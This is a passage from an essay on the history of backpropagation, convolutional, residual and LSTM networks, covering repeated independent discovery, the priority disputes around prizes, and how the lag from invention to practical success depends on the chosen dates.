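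Werbos said in his *Talking nets* interview that he encountered this belief when he asked Marvin Minsky, a leader of artificial intelligence at MIT, to support his doctoral work. He told Minsky that he could train networks with several layers if their units were differentiable. He brought a textbook with recordings of volleys of spikes from real neurons, and argued that the strength of a volley could vary smoothly. Minsky reportedly answered that everybody knew a neuron was a "1-0 spike generator", and that nobody would believe two non-biologists who denied it.

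Minsky gave other reasons for his low opinion of the method in an interview published in 1991. He remembered that Werbos had thought of it, but called it trivial and said that it learned slowly, tended to get stuck in local minima and perhaps needed too much computation for the computers of 1970. He did not mention neurons in the passage that Liu quotes.

The evidence that researchers held this belief is stronger than one remembered conversation. Werbos wrote in a 1982 paper, about a decade before the interview, that researchers in the 1950s had felt that a brain cell's output must be 1 or 0. Hinton also remembered that when he asked his research group in the mid-1980s for a volunteer to program backpropagation, his students told him that real neurons could send only bits, and all of them refused.

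### Linnainmaa's method for something else

Linnainmaa had no such belief to overcome, because his problem had nothing to do with neurons. He presented the method as a way to analyze rounding errors, so it reached people interested in them. In 1977 he went to Berkeley as a visiting scholar with William Kahan, whose group helped develop the standard for computer arithmetic. Linnainmaa told Griewank he did not think his thesis had any specific effect even on that standard.

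A few years later, Linnainmaa's main interest became artificial intelligence, which for him meant simulating and optimizing transport systems. Griewank mentions no attempt to train a neural network. If Linnainmaa never made one, he had the method and a job in the field that needed it, but did not connect the two.

Specialists in optimization could have used efficient methods for computing gradients too. Yet in 1982, six years after Linnainmaa's English paper, Wolfe complained of a "common misconception" that evaluating a function of n variables together with its gradient takes about n + 1 times as much work as evaluating the function alone. As late as 2014, Baydin and Pearlmutter wrote in *Automatic Differentiation of Algorithms for Machine Learning* that the general methods for computing derivatives by program had barely influenced machine learning.

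The variety of names probably made the method easier to overlook, because someone looking for a way to train hidden units in 1980 would have had no obvious term to look up. Werbos (2006), in *Backwards Differentiation in AD and Neural Nets*, lists "reverse mode", "full adjoint method" and "backpropagation" as names for the same calculation, which he had also called "dynamic feedback".

Werbos's early explanation of backpropagation was also an obstacle. He had arrived at the method by turning Sigmund Freud's idea of psychic energy into mathematics. In his reading of Freud, if A causes B and B carries an emotional charge, some of the charge flows back to A in proportion to the strength of the link, which resembles the backward pass. Werbos recalled that his thesis committee found the proposal unacceptable and told him to find a patron.

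### Werbos's long route into print

Earlier, in about 1971, Werbos had offered to write up the method for a computing course at Harvard. He recalled that Ho, co-author of the 1969 control textbook, doubted that it would work. The textbook contained a form of the backward calculation, so if Werbos remembered correctly, an expert had failed to recognize it in a new setting.

Minsky was one possible patron. Another was Stephen Grossberg, a neural network theorist, who told Werbos that his work was either already done or wrong. Linnainmaa's thesis and the control papers show that much of it had indeed been done. Werbos then reduced the method to its simplest form, and the committee replied that it would work but was too trivial for a Harvard doctorate.

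The political scientist Karl Deutsch rescued Werbos by suggesting that he fit Deutsch's theory of nationalism to real data. By Werbos's account, ten graduate students had already failed to do this. Werbos succeeded with backpropagation and received his doctorate in 1974 for his thesis, *Beyond Regression: New Tools for Prediction and Analysis in the Behavioral Sciences*.

The title did not mention the part that mattered to neural networks. In the spring of 1975 Werbos lent a copy to Laveen Kanal, a specialist in pattern recognition, and told him that it dealt with learning machines. Kanal lost track of it among the papers on his desk. He later wondered whether he would have paid more attention if the title had mentioned training multilayer neural networks, or whether he was by then so "tuned away" from the subject that it would have made no difference. His account is unusually valuable because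 he missed the method himself.

Werbos's other publications were no easier to find. He had programmed the method as a command in an MIT statistics package, and he recalled that it was first published in a software manual. In a 1978 journal article, he announced that "dynamic feedback" could calculate derivatives in one sweep, but the appendix explaining how was cut because of page limits. He also applied the method to a natural gas model for the US Department of Energy. He said the department found the results politically sensitive and delayed publication until the late 1980s. Widrow and Lehr described his work as "almost unknown" among scientists.

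### How much did language matter?

Even Linnainmaa's 1976 paper in English drew little response for more than ten years. This is rough evidence that his subject was a bigger obstacle than his language.

The evidence that language kept work from being noticed is mixed for Japanese research. Fukushima published the Neocognitron in English within a year, and both Waibel's group and Widrow and Lehr cited it. Zhang's group published an English article about two years after its Japanese conference paper. Galushkin's Russian book and Hochreiter's German thesis are stronger cases, since others later worked out much the same results in English.

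Isolating scientific communities from each other can have large effects. Clancy's *How common is independent discovery?* describes a study of the First World War by Iaria, Schwarz and Waldinger. After the war began, the share of citations that went to papers from enemy countries fell by 85 percent, and the titles of papers from the two sides became steadily less alike. When the Soviet Union opened up, the Harvard mathematician Persi Diaconis got help with a problem that had stumped him for 20 years. Soviet mathematicians had already done a lot of work on such problems.

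### Hinton and Rumelhart set it aside

Obscurity and language can't explain what happened in the group that made backpropagation famous. David Rumelhart, a psychologist in San Diego, became interested in neural networks at a conference in 1979 and decided to spend five years on them. He read the old literature with James McClelland and Hinton and concluded that the main task was to train more than one layer.

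Rumelhart started from Widrow's rule for a single layer. He treated the whole network as linear, worked out the derivatives, and then put S-shaped units back in. He recognized the result as gradient descent only afterwards. That was in 1982, and the group did not write its paper until the spring of 1985.

Hinton first told Rumelhart that the method could not "break symmetry". If all the hidden units start with the same weights, they all receive the same derivatives and stay identical, so a hundred of them are no more useful than one. The group later solved this by starting with random weights. Hinton next argued that the method would get stuck in local minima and so was not worth investigating.

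He did try one experiment, expecting that a network whose weights had been disturbed would relearn its old task much faster than it had first learned it. A network trained by backpropagation did not show this effect, so he inferred that the method was uninteresting. He later called this inference "crazy".

Hinton preferred the Boltzmann machine, a network whose units switch on and off at random. Training adjusts a weight by comparing how often the two connected units are on together when the network is given an example with how often they are on together when it runs freely. Hinton thought the theory beautiful, but in practice noise swamped the learning. Suppose the true frequencies are 52 and 50 percent, and the program estimates each from 100 independent samples. The true difference is 2 percentage points, but the typical error in the estimated difference is about 7. Reducing that error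 to 1 point would take about 5,000 samples for each frequency.

Terrence Sejnowski, Hinton's collaborator on Boltzmann machines, learned of backpropagation from Rumelhart in 1983 and tried it at once. He found it about ten times faster than the Boltzmann machine, and more accurate if he let it run longer. If the group had been choosing methods because computing power was short, it should have favored backpropagation. But Hinton kept working on Boltzmann machines for more than a year because he found their theory more satisfying.

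Rumelhart also had doubts about backpropagation, which was slow and took more than 1,000 steps to learn. He considered using it for a network that turned English verbs into their past tenses, but he and McClelland found a richer way to describe the input, which made hidden units unnecessary. At a meeting in Pittsburgh in 1983, he had slides ready for two talks and chose the one on competitive learning, in which units compete to respond to each input without being given correct answers. He returned to backpropagation in about 1984.

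When his students refused to help, Hinton wrote a program himself in a weekend. He tested it on a network with eight inputs, three hidden units and eight outputs, connected by only 48 weights, not counting biases. The network had to switch on the output that matched the active input. Three on-off units have exactly eight combinations, so he expected to find one for each input. He didn't see that pattern in the weights and briefly concluded that the method had failed, but then he looked at the error and found that it was zero.

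### How unusual is repeated discovery?

Sociologists have long used cases like this to argue that discoveries are inevitable. (Roughly) Daily (2025) recounts that Alexander Graham Bell filed his telephone patent in 1876 hours before Elisha Gray reached the patent office. In 1922 William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed 148 inventions that several people had made independently. According to AcaWiki's summary, *Are Inventions Inevitable?*, they concluded that an invention does not depend on any one inventor once its preconditions are in place.

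The sociologist Robert Merton counted a discovery as multiple whether it was repeated almost at once or many years later. In *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science* (Merton, 1963), he argued that a discovery becomes virtually inevitable once the necessary knowledge and tools have accumulated and enough investigators are paying attention to the problem. He added that scholars had kept rediscovering this idea for centuries without developing it.

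The mathematics of backpropagation was ready by 1960, but the attention came later. Widrow and Lehr date Parker's rediscovery to 1982, the same year as Rumelhart's, and LeCun's version followed in 1985. These close dates fit both a revival of interest in hidden units and the arrival of cheaper computers, which are among Merton's "tools", so we can't tell from the dates alone which condition had been missing.

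A list of examples also cannot show how common multiple discovery is, so Clancy looked for studies that counted ideas found by only one person as well as those found by several.

| Study | What the researchers counted | Rate of independent discovery |
|---|---|---|
| Hagstrom, survey of 1,947 academics in 1966 | Researchers whom others had already beaten to their current result | 1.2%, or roughly 2.5% over a whole project |
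| Hill and Stein, structural biology, 1999–2017 | Proteins that separate teams worked out at about the same time | 2.9% |
| Painter and colleagues, evolutionary medicine, 2007–2011 | New technical terms that more than one paper introduced in the same year | 5.6%, probably too high |
| Ganguli, Lin and Reynolds, US patents, 1998–2014 | Official disputes over who invented something first | About 0.02% |

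Clancy then asked what would happen if the first discoverer dropped an idea. If someone else had a 2 to 3 percent chance of publishing it each year, the chance that nobody had done so after 20 years would be 54 to 67 percent. At the same rates, we would expect fewer than one rediscovery in the 26 years from 1960 to 1986. Backpropagation had about nine, though some were only partial versions.

So backpropagation was a very unusual idea, at least by this rough comparison. Clancy concludes that independent discovery is more common for important ideas, and many fields needed an efficient way to compute gradients. Obscurity also raised the number of rediscoveries, because people who have read about a method don't usually invent it again. Nine rediscoveries are good evidence that researchers had what they needed to discover the method and that news of it spread poorly.

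### Papers that sleep for decades

Researchers who study citations call a paper a "sleeping beauty" if other scientists ignore it for years and then suddenly begin to cite it. Ke, Ferrara and colleagues measured this pattern in 22 million papers spanning more than a century in *Defining and identifying sleeping beauties in science* (2015). Earlier studies had found few such papers, but their results depended on arbitrary cut-offs for how long a paper had been ignored and how many citations it then received.

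Their measure, the beauty coefficient B, avoids cut-offs. It draws a straight line from the paper's citations in its first year to those in its peak year, and adds up how far the paper fell below the line in each year between:

B = Σ (ℓₜ − cₜ) / max(1, cₜ), summed from publication to the peak year

Here cₜ is the number of citations in year t and ℓₜ is the height of the line. Suppose a paper gets no citations in its first ten years (years 0 to 9) and 20 in year 10. The line rises by 2 a year, so B = 0 + 2 + 4 + … + 18 = 90. A paper whose citations grew by 2 every year would score 0. Einstein, Podolsky and Rosen's 1935 paper on quantum mechanics scores 2,258, according to Physics Today's *Kissed by a prince* (2015).

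Ke and colleagues found a continuous range of scores, with no clear boundary between sleeping beauties and ordinary papers. Indiana University reported that they also had no way to predict when a paper would wake up. According to Pacific Standard's *The Sleeping Beauties of Science*, many papers seem to wake up when researchers in another discipline find them, a pattern that fits this history.

But neural network researchers worked out the method again themselves rather than finding it in Linnainmaa's paper. His thesis had almost no citations before the 2010s, according to Liu. Delayed recognition therefore explains how Linnainmaa eventually got credit, but it has little to do with how the method reached its users. A citation database may also miss a master's thesis or a software manual.

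Most neglected papers do not turn out to be valuable. Filippo Radicchi, one of Ke's co-authors, told Nature (2015) that he would expect a ten-year-old paper without citations never to be cited. A researcher in 1980 had no easy way to know which of thousands of unread reports contained something useful.

### How far to trust the recollections

The archive record for *Interview with David E. Rumelhart* (Anderson and Rosenfeld, 1993) dates the interview to March 30, 1993, about eleven years after the events that matter most. Werbos was looking back more than 20 years. By then people knew that backpropagation worked, which makes earlier doubts look sillier than they may have seemed at the time.

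Werbos retold some of these stories to Mind Matters in 2021. In both versions Minsky refuses to help because he fears for his reputation. In the later one, Werbos adds that he offered to make Minsky a co-author, and he leaves out the argument about spikes. In 1993 he said that Ho was on his committee, but in 2021 he said that Ho was not on the thesis committee. He may have meant two different committees. Werbos seems to remember the refusals consistently, but the dialogue shouldn't be read as a transcript. He also said that he had posted his 1972 thesis proposal online, so historians can check at least that part of the story against a document.

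The choice of interviewees is a bigger problem. *Talking nets* includes Widrow, Rumelhart, Sejnowski, Werbos and Hinton, but not Linnainmaa, Amari, Fukushima, Galushkin or Parker. It also leaves out anyone who tried smooth units in 1970, ran out of computer time and gave up. Successful people tend to describe obstacles that persistence could overcome, so their accounts probably understate how much computers mattered. Aleksander complained in his review of the book, *Pioneering brain workers*, that parts of it exaggerated the field's achievements.

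Some of the testimony is more believable because it goes against the speaker's interest. Hinton described how he argued against his own most famous paper, Kanal admitted that he had neglected the thesis, and Rumelhart conceded that his group should perhaps have searched harder for earlier work.

### Which obstacles needed no faster computer?

To replace the sharp threshold, researchers needed a different function and a willingness to ignore the official model of the neuron. If Schmidhuber's account of Amari and Saito is right, computers of the late 1960s could already train hidden units on a small problem. Journals could also have printed Werbos's appendix, and a plainer title or a translation would have taken little effort. However, Kanal's doubts suggest that readers had to be interested in neural networks first.

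Connecting the fields was harder, because someone had to learn through conversation and reading that rounding errors, flight paths and neural networks involved the same calculation. Linnainmaa's work began to get attention after a telephone call from Griewank.

The doubts about slow learning and local minima are different, because mathematics could not show how often gradient descent would get stuck in practice, and the available machines limited the experiments that could. Liu suspects that cheap computing and plentiful data would have revealed much earlier that most local minima are nearly as good as the best solution. Still, Hinton's 48-weight test and the even smaller symmetry network were enough to change minds in 1985 and 1986. Faster computers would have made such tests quicker to run, which would have mattered most to people who expected them to fail.

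## What do the priority disputes turn on?

Most public disputes over these methods mix three questions. The first is what happened, such as who published first and who knew of whose work. The second is whether an early method and a later one are the same. The third is whether credit belongs to the first person to publish a method or to the person who showed that it mattered. People often answer one question with evidence about another, which is partly why the disputes have lasted more than ten years.

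### The review in *Nature*, 2015

In May 2015 LeCun, Bengio and Hinton published a review of deep learning in *Nature*. A few weeks later Schmidhuber (2015), in *Critique of Paper by "Deep Learning Conspiracy" (Nature 521 p 436)*, made nine complaints about it. (He wrote that the three men called themselves the "deep learning conspiracy".)

Schmidhuber complained that the 2015 review "Deep learning" cited its authors' own papers and Werbos's thesis on backpropagation, but not Kelley, Bryson or Linnainmaa. He also objected to its statement that mainstream computer vision had "largely forsaken" convolutional networks until AlexNet won the ImageNet competition in 2012. DanNet had won a prominent contest in 2011, and he considered AlexNet very similar to it. He proposed that the inventor of a method should get credit for inventing it and the popularizer only for popularizing it, and that anyone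 who reinvents a method and later learns of the original should say so.

A Chinese account of the quarrel, *深度学习大神也撕逼?*, summarizes LeCun's reply. LeCun saw no point in answering item by item. He granted that others had thought of using the chain rule and convolution, but said they had not understood how to apply these ideas to machine learning or had not made them work. He also pointed out that his 1987 thesis had connected backpropagation with the "adjoint method" of control theory. He recalled that reviewers had rejected countless papers about convolutional networks when they were out of fashion.

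The two sides disagree less about the facts than their tone suggests. DanNet's victory shows that convolutional networks worked, but it doesn't show that most vision researchers had accepted them, since a method can win contests while reviewers reject papers about it. But LeCun's main argument doesn't answer the complaint about citations, because Linnainmaa could deserve a mention in a review of the field even if he deserved no credit for training neural networks.

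### Hinton's 2019 Honda Prize

In September 2019 Honda (2019) announced that its foundation would give the Honda Prize to Hinton for pioneering research in deep learning. The following year Schmidhuber published a 6,300-word critique of the press release. He acknowledged that Hinton had made significant contributions, but listed six "false and/or misleading attributions", including the invention of backpropagation.

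Hinton replied on Reddit, "I have never claimed that I invented backpropagation." He wrote that Rumelhart had invented it independently, long after people in other fields had, and that the group had failed to cite earlier inventors because it did not know the history. He did claim to have clearly demonstrated that backpropagation could learn interesting internal representations, and he said that this had made it popular.

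The two men therefore agree that Hinton did not invent backpropagation, but they still disagree about how to describe what he did. In 2014 Schmidhuber had written that the 1986 paper "significantly contributed to the popularisation" of backpropagation for neural networks. Hinton was claiming more than publicity, because an experiment that showed what hidden units could learn was itself a finding. Schmidhuber's rule covers inventors and popularizers, but not people who discover by experiment that a known method works.

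Oriol Vinyals, a researcher at Google DeepMind, responded to the exchange by suggesting that people credit ideas instead of individuals. That might end the arguments over prizes, but historians would still have to decide when each idea appeared.

### The Nobel Prize, 2024

The argument intensified in October 2024, when the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Scientific Background to the Nobel Prize in Physics 2024* (2024) announced the award to John Hopfield and Hinton for "foundational discoveries and inventions that enable machine learning with artificial neural networks".

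Several objections to the Nobel Prize concerned backpropagation. A commentary in Fortune (2024) criticized the omission of Werbos and Amari. Stephen Grossberg, in *Some scientific history that I experienced relevant to the recent Nobel Prizes*, listed Amari, Werbos and Parker among those who had developed the method before Hinton. But the prize mainly recognized two other inventions, the Hopfield network and the Boltzmann machine. Even Schmidhuber says that the committee's background document correctly cites Linnainmaa for publishing backpropagation and Werbos for first applying it to neural networks.

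Amari's supporters have a stronger argument about the Hopfield network, a recurrent network that stores patterns in its weights. Given a damaged or incomplete pattern, it changes the states of its units until it reaches a stored one. Durham University's *Japanese scientists were pioneers of AI, yet they're being written out of its history* (2024) points out that Amari described a mathematically equivalent learning algorithm in 1972, ten years before Hopfield. It adds that the Japanese and North American groups reached their conclusions independently.

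Schmidhuber went further in March 2025, when a research institute announced a panel discussion of the award. Replying in the thread *IAIFI Research Panel*, begun by Bradford (2025), he called the award "a Nobel Prize for plagiarism". He acknowledged that Hopfield had added an analysis of how many patterns the network can store and a mathematical argument that it settles into a stable state. Hopfield's argument applies when the units update one at a time, whereas Amari's units updated together. Schmidhuber says this difference hardly matters in practice.

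Whether a network settles can depend on whether its units update together or one at a time. For example, if two units copy each other and start at +1 and −1, they swap values forever when they update together. If the first unit updates before the second, it changes to −1 and both stay there. We can't infer much from two units about a large network with many stored patterns, so Schmidhuber may be right about practice. But a proof that the network settles is still an addition, so it seems fair to credit Amari with the network and Hopfield with that part of its theory.

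The charge of plagiarism is harder to support. Schmidhuber notes that Hopfield cited papers by Amari from 1977 and 1978 on a different subject, but not the one from 1972. Those citations show that Hopfield knew of Amari, but they don't establish that he had read the 1972 paper. Schmidhuber says the plagiarism may have been partly unintentional, and his case rests largely on what happened afterwards. Hopfield's 2007 survey of Hopfield networks, by Schmidhuber's account, still did not cite the 1972 paper. If so, it is reasonable to complain about the omission whether or not Hopfield copied anything.

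Grossberg claimed priority over Hopfield too. In an exchange that Grossberg (2024) sent to a neuroscience mailing list, Sara Solla objected that he was comparing his work with Hopfield's 1984 paper and ignoring the 1982 one, which had 27,946 citations. The earlier date matters for priority, but the citation count is evidence only of influence, and such counts can be misleading even as evidence of that. Schmidhuber says Google Scholar lists 55,000 citations for one of the 1986 backpropagation publications, about half of which belong to the whole book it appeared in.

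### Did LeCun invent convolutional networks?

In November 2025, Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and frequent critic of LeCun, argued in *The false glorification of Yann LeCun* that LeCun neither invented convolutional networks nor was the first to train them by backpropagation. Marcus credited Fukushima with the foundational work of 1979–80 and Zhang's group with adding backpropagation in 1988.

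The dates are mostly correct, but they settle less than Marcus suggests. Fukushima had the layout first, but two other groups trained shared filters by backpropagation before Zhang's group did, and LeCun's group still has the best claim to the first network with all four parts. Marcus and LeCun's defenders can accept the same chronology and still disagree about who came first, because they are dating different things.

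### Highway networks and residual networks

In September 2025 Schmidhuber released *Who invented deep residual learning?*, which describes *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition*, by Kaiming He and colleagues at Microsoft, as the most cited scientific article of the 21st century. The Microsoft paper came out in December 2015, seven months after Schmidhuber's group introduced highway networks.

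Kaiming He and colleagues did mention highway networks, but called them "concurrent" with their own work. They treated their design as different because a highway network's gates can close and block the direct path, which always stays open in a residual network, and because highway networks had not shown gains in accuracy at extreme depths, such as more than 100 layers.

The publication dates can't settle whether the work on the two designs was "concurrent", because two groups can work at the same time and publish seven months apart. But He and colleagues knew of highway networks by the time they published, so readers could reasonably expect them to say whether the earlier design had influenced theirs.

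Outside researchers soon disagreed about whether the designs were the same. *Inception-v4, Inception-ResNet and the Impact of Residual Connections on Learning* (2016) credits He and colleagues with introducing residual connections. *Residual Networks Behave Like Ensembles of Relatively Shallow Networks* (2016) instead treats residual networks as a special case of highway networks and says the two are equivalent when the gate is fixed at 0.5.

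This equivalence is looser than it sounds. In the simpler version of a highway network, a gate of T lets through a share 1 − T of the input, so a value of 0.5 gives:

y = 0.5x + 0.5H(x)

A highway layer with a single gate set to one half outputs half of what a residual layer does, (x + H(x))/2 instead of x + H(x). After 20 such layers, the direct path would carry only about a millionth of the original signal unless something restored its strength. Only the more general highway formula, with two separate gates, matches the residual layer exactly, when both gates equal 1. *Development of Skip Connection in Deep Neural Networks for Computer Vision* (2024) accepts this relationship but says a highway network would have difficulty reaching that state because it learns each gate separately. It also says the motives differed, since highway networks borrowed gates from LSTM, while He and colleagues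 wanted each layer to learn only a correction to its input.

The residual network is therefore simpler than its predecessor and closely related to it. Removing the gates was a small change to the formula, but a large and successful experiment showed that it was worth making. However, *Inception-v4* reported that competitive very deep networks could be trained without residual connections, although the connections greatly sped up training.

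### LeCun's equation for everything

Schmidhuber and LeCun were still arguing in 2026, this time about the joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), which LeCun proposed in 2022. A JEPA system predicts a compact description of missing data rather than every detail of it. Schmidhuber considers it essentially the same as Predictability Maximization, which he and Daniel Prelinger described in 1992. When Schmidhuber first said so in 2022, LeCun answered that he did not want a "sterile dispute" and that neither of them had invented many of the underlying concepts.

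LeCun answered in 2026 with a joke, which appears in the Lifeboat Foundation's *The 2022 JEPA is essentially the 1992 PMAX*. He said he had invented everything because he had written f(x) = 0 in high school, and every theory and algorithm is a special case of this equation with suitable definitions of f and x.

The joke makes the fair point that a sufficiently vague description will cover almost any later method, but it doesn't show that a particular claim is vague. One way to test a claim is to ask what somebody would have to add to the old document to build the new method. Nobody could build anything from f(x) = 0. Linnainmaa's algorithm could compute the gradient for a neural network without any changes, although someone would have to think of using it that way. The Neocognitron would need a different training rule. By this test, the case for calling the old and new methods the same is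 stronger for backpropagation than for convolutional networks.

### The case for the first publisher

Schmidhuber's best argument is that anyone can check the dates. He told Analytics India Magazine that science settles priority disputes by facts such as the time stamps of publications and patents, not by how many people agree or how often they post. A person can also deserve credit for an idea without building its later applications. Schmidhuber gave the example of Einstein, who did not build GPS, though it depends on his ideas.

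Strict priority also protects inventors who are bad at publicity or write in a language that few of their colleagues read. Marcus presents this argument for Werbos in *Two Nobel Prizes for AI, and Two Paths Forward*. Voltaire helped spread Newton's discoveries in continental Europe, but they were still Newton's. The rule also encourages researchers to search the old literature and correct their mistakes when they find a predecessor.

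LeCun had earlier told the same magazine that Schmidhuber gives anyone with "the germ of an idea" the credit for everything that follows. A time stamp shows when a document appeared, but someone still has to judge whether it contains the later method. Even if the algorithm in Linnainmaa's thesis matches the later method perfectly, the thesis gave no reason to think that a neural network trained with it would learn anything useful.

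### The case for the one who made it work

The behavior of backpropagation's own discoverers is the best evidence that the experiments contributed something the method itself did not. Rumelhart had the method in 1982, and Hinton argued against it. Even the people who knew it best seem to have needed experiments to convince them of its value.

The argument came up again on June 18, 2026, when *Munich 1991* (Ha and Schmidhuber, 2026) traced the current AI boom to Schmidhuber's group. David Ha, of Sakana AI, wrote that researchers had published "virtually every core building block" of modern systems within a few months of 1991. akmaier replied that having an idea in a technical report was not the same as making it work at the scale and with the reliability people now depend on. But akmaier also thought it was wrong to dismiss highway networks as merely "concurrent" background to residual networks.

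This standard is flawed too, because it favors people with better equipment. Schmidhuber estimates that computing was about 1,000 times cheaper in 1985 than in 1970, so Rumelhart's group could run experiments that would have cost Linnainmaa far more. The standard also has no natural threshold. A method might begin to matter when it solves a small puzzle, when it is used to read real mail or when an entire industry adopts it. Researchers who give a decisive demonstration still have a duty to cite earlier work, and Schmidhuber's opponents have answered this part of his complaint least well.

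### What the prizes reward

The Franklin Institute gave Fukushima its 2021 Bower Award for "his invention of the first deep convolutional neural network", which credits him with priority based on the network's layout alone. The 2018 Turing Award went to Bengio, Hinton and LeCun. According to AIhub's *#AAAI20 Turing Award session* (2020), it honored "conceptual and engineering breakthroughs" that had made deep neural networks a critical part of computing. The Turing Award was therefore for results, and a committee could consistently have given both prizes.

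Other award citations also emphasize results or leave the basis vague. The jury for the 2022 Princess of Asturias Award, in a statement quoted by the University of Toronto, listed advances from speech recognition to medical diagnosis and called the winners' impact extraordinary. LeCun shared that prize, and in 2025 he received a Queen Elizabeth Prize for "seminal contributions" to modern machine learning, according to the Courant Institute's *Yann LeCun has been awarded Queen Elizabeth Prize for Engineering*. Such phrases are difficult to dispute because they don't say who did what first. Longer justifications are easier to dispute, and Schmidhuber (2022), in *Scientific Integrity and the History of Deep Learning*, announced a point-by-point critique of the one for the Turing Award.

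The Nobel citation is more open to priority disputes because its wording, "discoveries and inventions", invites a comparison of dates. The committee also cannot easily defend Hinton's share by pointing to the practical success of the Boltzmann machine, which Hinton called "a great idea that never worked that well" in an interview for the University of Edinburgh. In the same interview he said that he had been "involved in introducing backpropagation" and showing that it learned good representations for words, a more modest claim than many of the press reports made for him.

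### Who has an interest?

Schmidhuber openly addressed his position in his 2022 history, writing that he had a duty to record and promote what he knew, "even if that seems to imply a conflict of interest". He said this meant giving prominence to his own team's work, because the most cited neural networks were based on it, and he left future historians to correct any bias.

This conflict most affects his claims about DanNet, LSTM and highway networks, which benefit him directly and so need more independent support. When he credits Linnainmaa, Amari or Fukushima, he claims no invention for his own laboratory, although he does reduce his rivals' standing.

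His opponents' reputations and prizes also depend on how people tell this history. LeCun benefits from a standard that rewards working systems, and Hinton from one that rewards demonstrations. Grossberg was defending his own models. Marcus is not a neutral judge of LeCun either. *Marcus weighs in (mostly) for LeCun* lists people whose work Marcus says LeCun ignored or belittled, including Ha, Schmidhuber and Marcus himself.

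### The dates behind the arguments

The table gives the date each argument implies, even where the person making it did not name one.

| Position | Criterion it implies | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Schmidhuber: Linnainmaa invented backpropagation | First appearance, for any calculation | 1970 |
| Grossberg and others: Werbos came before Hinton | First appearance, for neural networks | 1974 |
| Amari's supporters: he anticipated backpropagation | First appearance of gradient descent for all layers | 1967 |
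| Hinton: he showed what backpropagation could learn | Working demonstration | 1986 |
| Franklin Institute: Fukushima invented the convolutional network | First appearance, layout only | 1979 |
| LeCun: credit belongs to those who made the ideas work | Working demonstration, on images | 1989 |
| Schmidhuber: DanNet succeeded before AlexNet | Usable recipe, judged by contest wins | 2011 |
| Schmidhuber: residual learning began with Hochreiter | First appearance of the self-connection | 1991 |
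| He and colleagues: highway networks had not shown gains at extreme depth | Working demonstration, for very deep networks | 2015 |

People do not always keep to one criterion. Schmidhuber dates convolutional networks from Fukushima's layout, which had not yet produced strong results, but appeals to contest victories when he compares DanNet with AlexNet. LeCun argues that working systems matter more than early ideas, but he also cited his own 1987 thesis for an early theoretical connection. Changing criteria is legitimate when the question changes from who had an idea to who made it work. But a lag counted from Linnainmaa's thesis measures something different from one counted from Hinton's demonstration, even when both end with AlexNet.

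## How far does the measured lag move with the chosen date?

The lag for backpropagation, counted to AlexNet's victory in 2012, is 42 years from Linnainmaa's thesis and 26 years from the *Nature* paper. An explanation of the longer lag must also cover the 16 years between the thesis and the paper, when few people had a reason to try the method.

### Three intervals

Counted from first appearance, the lag L splits into three intervals:

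L = (demonstration − first appearance) + (recipe − demonstration) + (payoff − recipe)

Before the demonstration, the method exists on paper, but nobody has shown that it is useful. Neglect, an obscure journal or a mistaken belief about neurons can each explain a long delay at this stage. Between the demonstration and the recipe, people know that the method can work but cannot reliably make it work themselves. After the recipe, they still have to collect data, find enough computing power and persuade others to use the method.

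The table uses 2012 as the year of practical success for backpropagation and convolutional networks. For LSTM, it uses 2015, when Google added LSTM to speech recognition on Android phones.

| Method | First appearance to demonstration | Demonstration to recipe | Recipe to payoff | Whole lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backpropagation, recipe dated 1986 | 16 years (1970–1986) | 0 | 26 | 42 |
| Backpropagation, recipe dated 2010 | 16 years (1970–1986) | 24 | 2 | 42 |
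| Convolutional network, recipe for digits, 1998 | 8 years (1979–1987) | 11 | 14 | 33 |
| Convolutional network, recipe for photographs, 2012 | 8 years (1979–1987) | 25 | 0 | 33 |
| LSTM, recipe dated 2005 | 2 years (1995–1997) | 8 | 10 | 20 |

The recipe date doesn't change the total lag, but it changes which part of the lag needs explaining. If good instructions for backpropagation existed in 1986, people had them for 26 years before the big success in 2012. If the instructions for deep networks came only in 2010, the success followed within about two years, and the puzzle is why the instructions took so long to appear.

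Measured from first appearance, backpropagation's lag is about twice as long as LSTM's. Measured from the working demonstration, backpropagation and convolutional networks have almost the same lag, at 26 and 25 years. But this is weak evidence of a general rule, because both lags end with AlexNet, which used both methods.

Mixing dates from different definitions can produce a meaningless lag. Suppose we date the invention of the convolutional network to the zip code network of 1989, because it had all four parts, but date the working demonstration to Waibel's time-delay network of 1987. The first interval is then minus two years. The time-delay network had no downsampling between its layers, so the two dates belong to different inventions.

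Each starting point also biases the lag. Lags from first appearance can only grow as historians find older documents. In 1989 the earliest known instance of backpropagation was a control textbook from 1969, which would make the lag 43 years. Counting from Kelley's 1960 paper makes it 52. Lags from the usable recipe are biased toward being too short. If the recipe for photographs is whatever first won a major contest with photographs, the lag is zero by definition.

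### Moving the payoff

If the lag ends at the first commercial use, as it did for Enos, then the lag for convolutional networks ended well before AlexNet, when AT&T used LeNet-5 to read bank checks. The next table dates this use to 1998, when the LeNet-5 paper appeared.

| Payoff | Backpropagation from 1970 | Backpropagation from 1986 | Convolutional network from 1979 | Convolutional network from 1989 |
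|---|---|---|---|---|
| Check reading, 1998 | 28 | 12 | 19 | 9 |
| DanNet's first contest wins, 2011 | 41 | 25 | 32 | 22 |
| AlexNet, 2012 | 42 | 26 | 33 | 23 |

The lag for convolutional networks hardly changes whether it ends at DanNet or AlexNet, though the choice matters a great deal to the people who built them. Ending the lag at check reading instead shortens it by 14 years. Using the later invention date as well reduces it to nine years, which is not unusual for an industrial laboratory turning an idea into a product.

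The lag for LSTM varies by a similar amount. LSTM won its first contests in 2009 and was used in translation by 2017, so the lag from 1995 is 14 to 22 years. The lag is 9 to 17 years if counted from the forget gate in 2000.

The end date chosen for a lag should depend on the question. It should be 2012 if the question is why computers were so slow to recognize ordinary photographs, and in the 1990s if the question is how long the method went without a commercial use. It is a mistake to treat the whole lag to 2012 as time when the method was useless.

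### Six advances and their ingredients

Alexander Wissner-Gross, a scientist and entrepreneur, used lags to argue about the causes of advances in AI in his 2016 Edge essay *Datasets Over Algorithms*. For six well-publicized AI successes from the previous 30 years, he counted how many years earlier the main algorithm had been published and the main dataset had become available. The dates in the table are calculated from his counts.

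| Success | Algorithm | Lag | Dataset | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speech recognition, 1994 | Hidden Markov model, 1984 | 10 | Spoken *Wall Street Journal* articles and other texts, 1991 | 3 |
| Deep Blue beats Kasparov at chess, 1997 | NegaScout, 1983 | 14 | 700,000 grandmaster games, 1991 | 6 |
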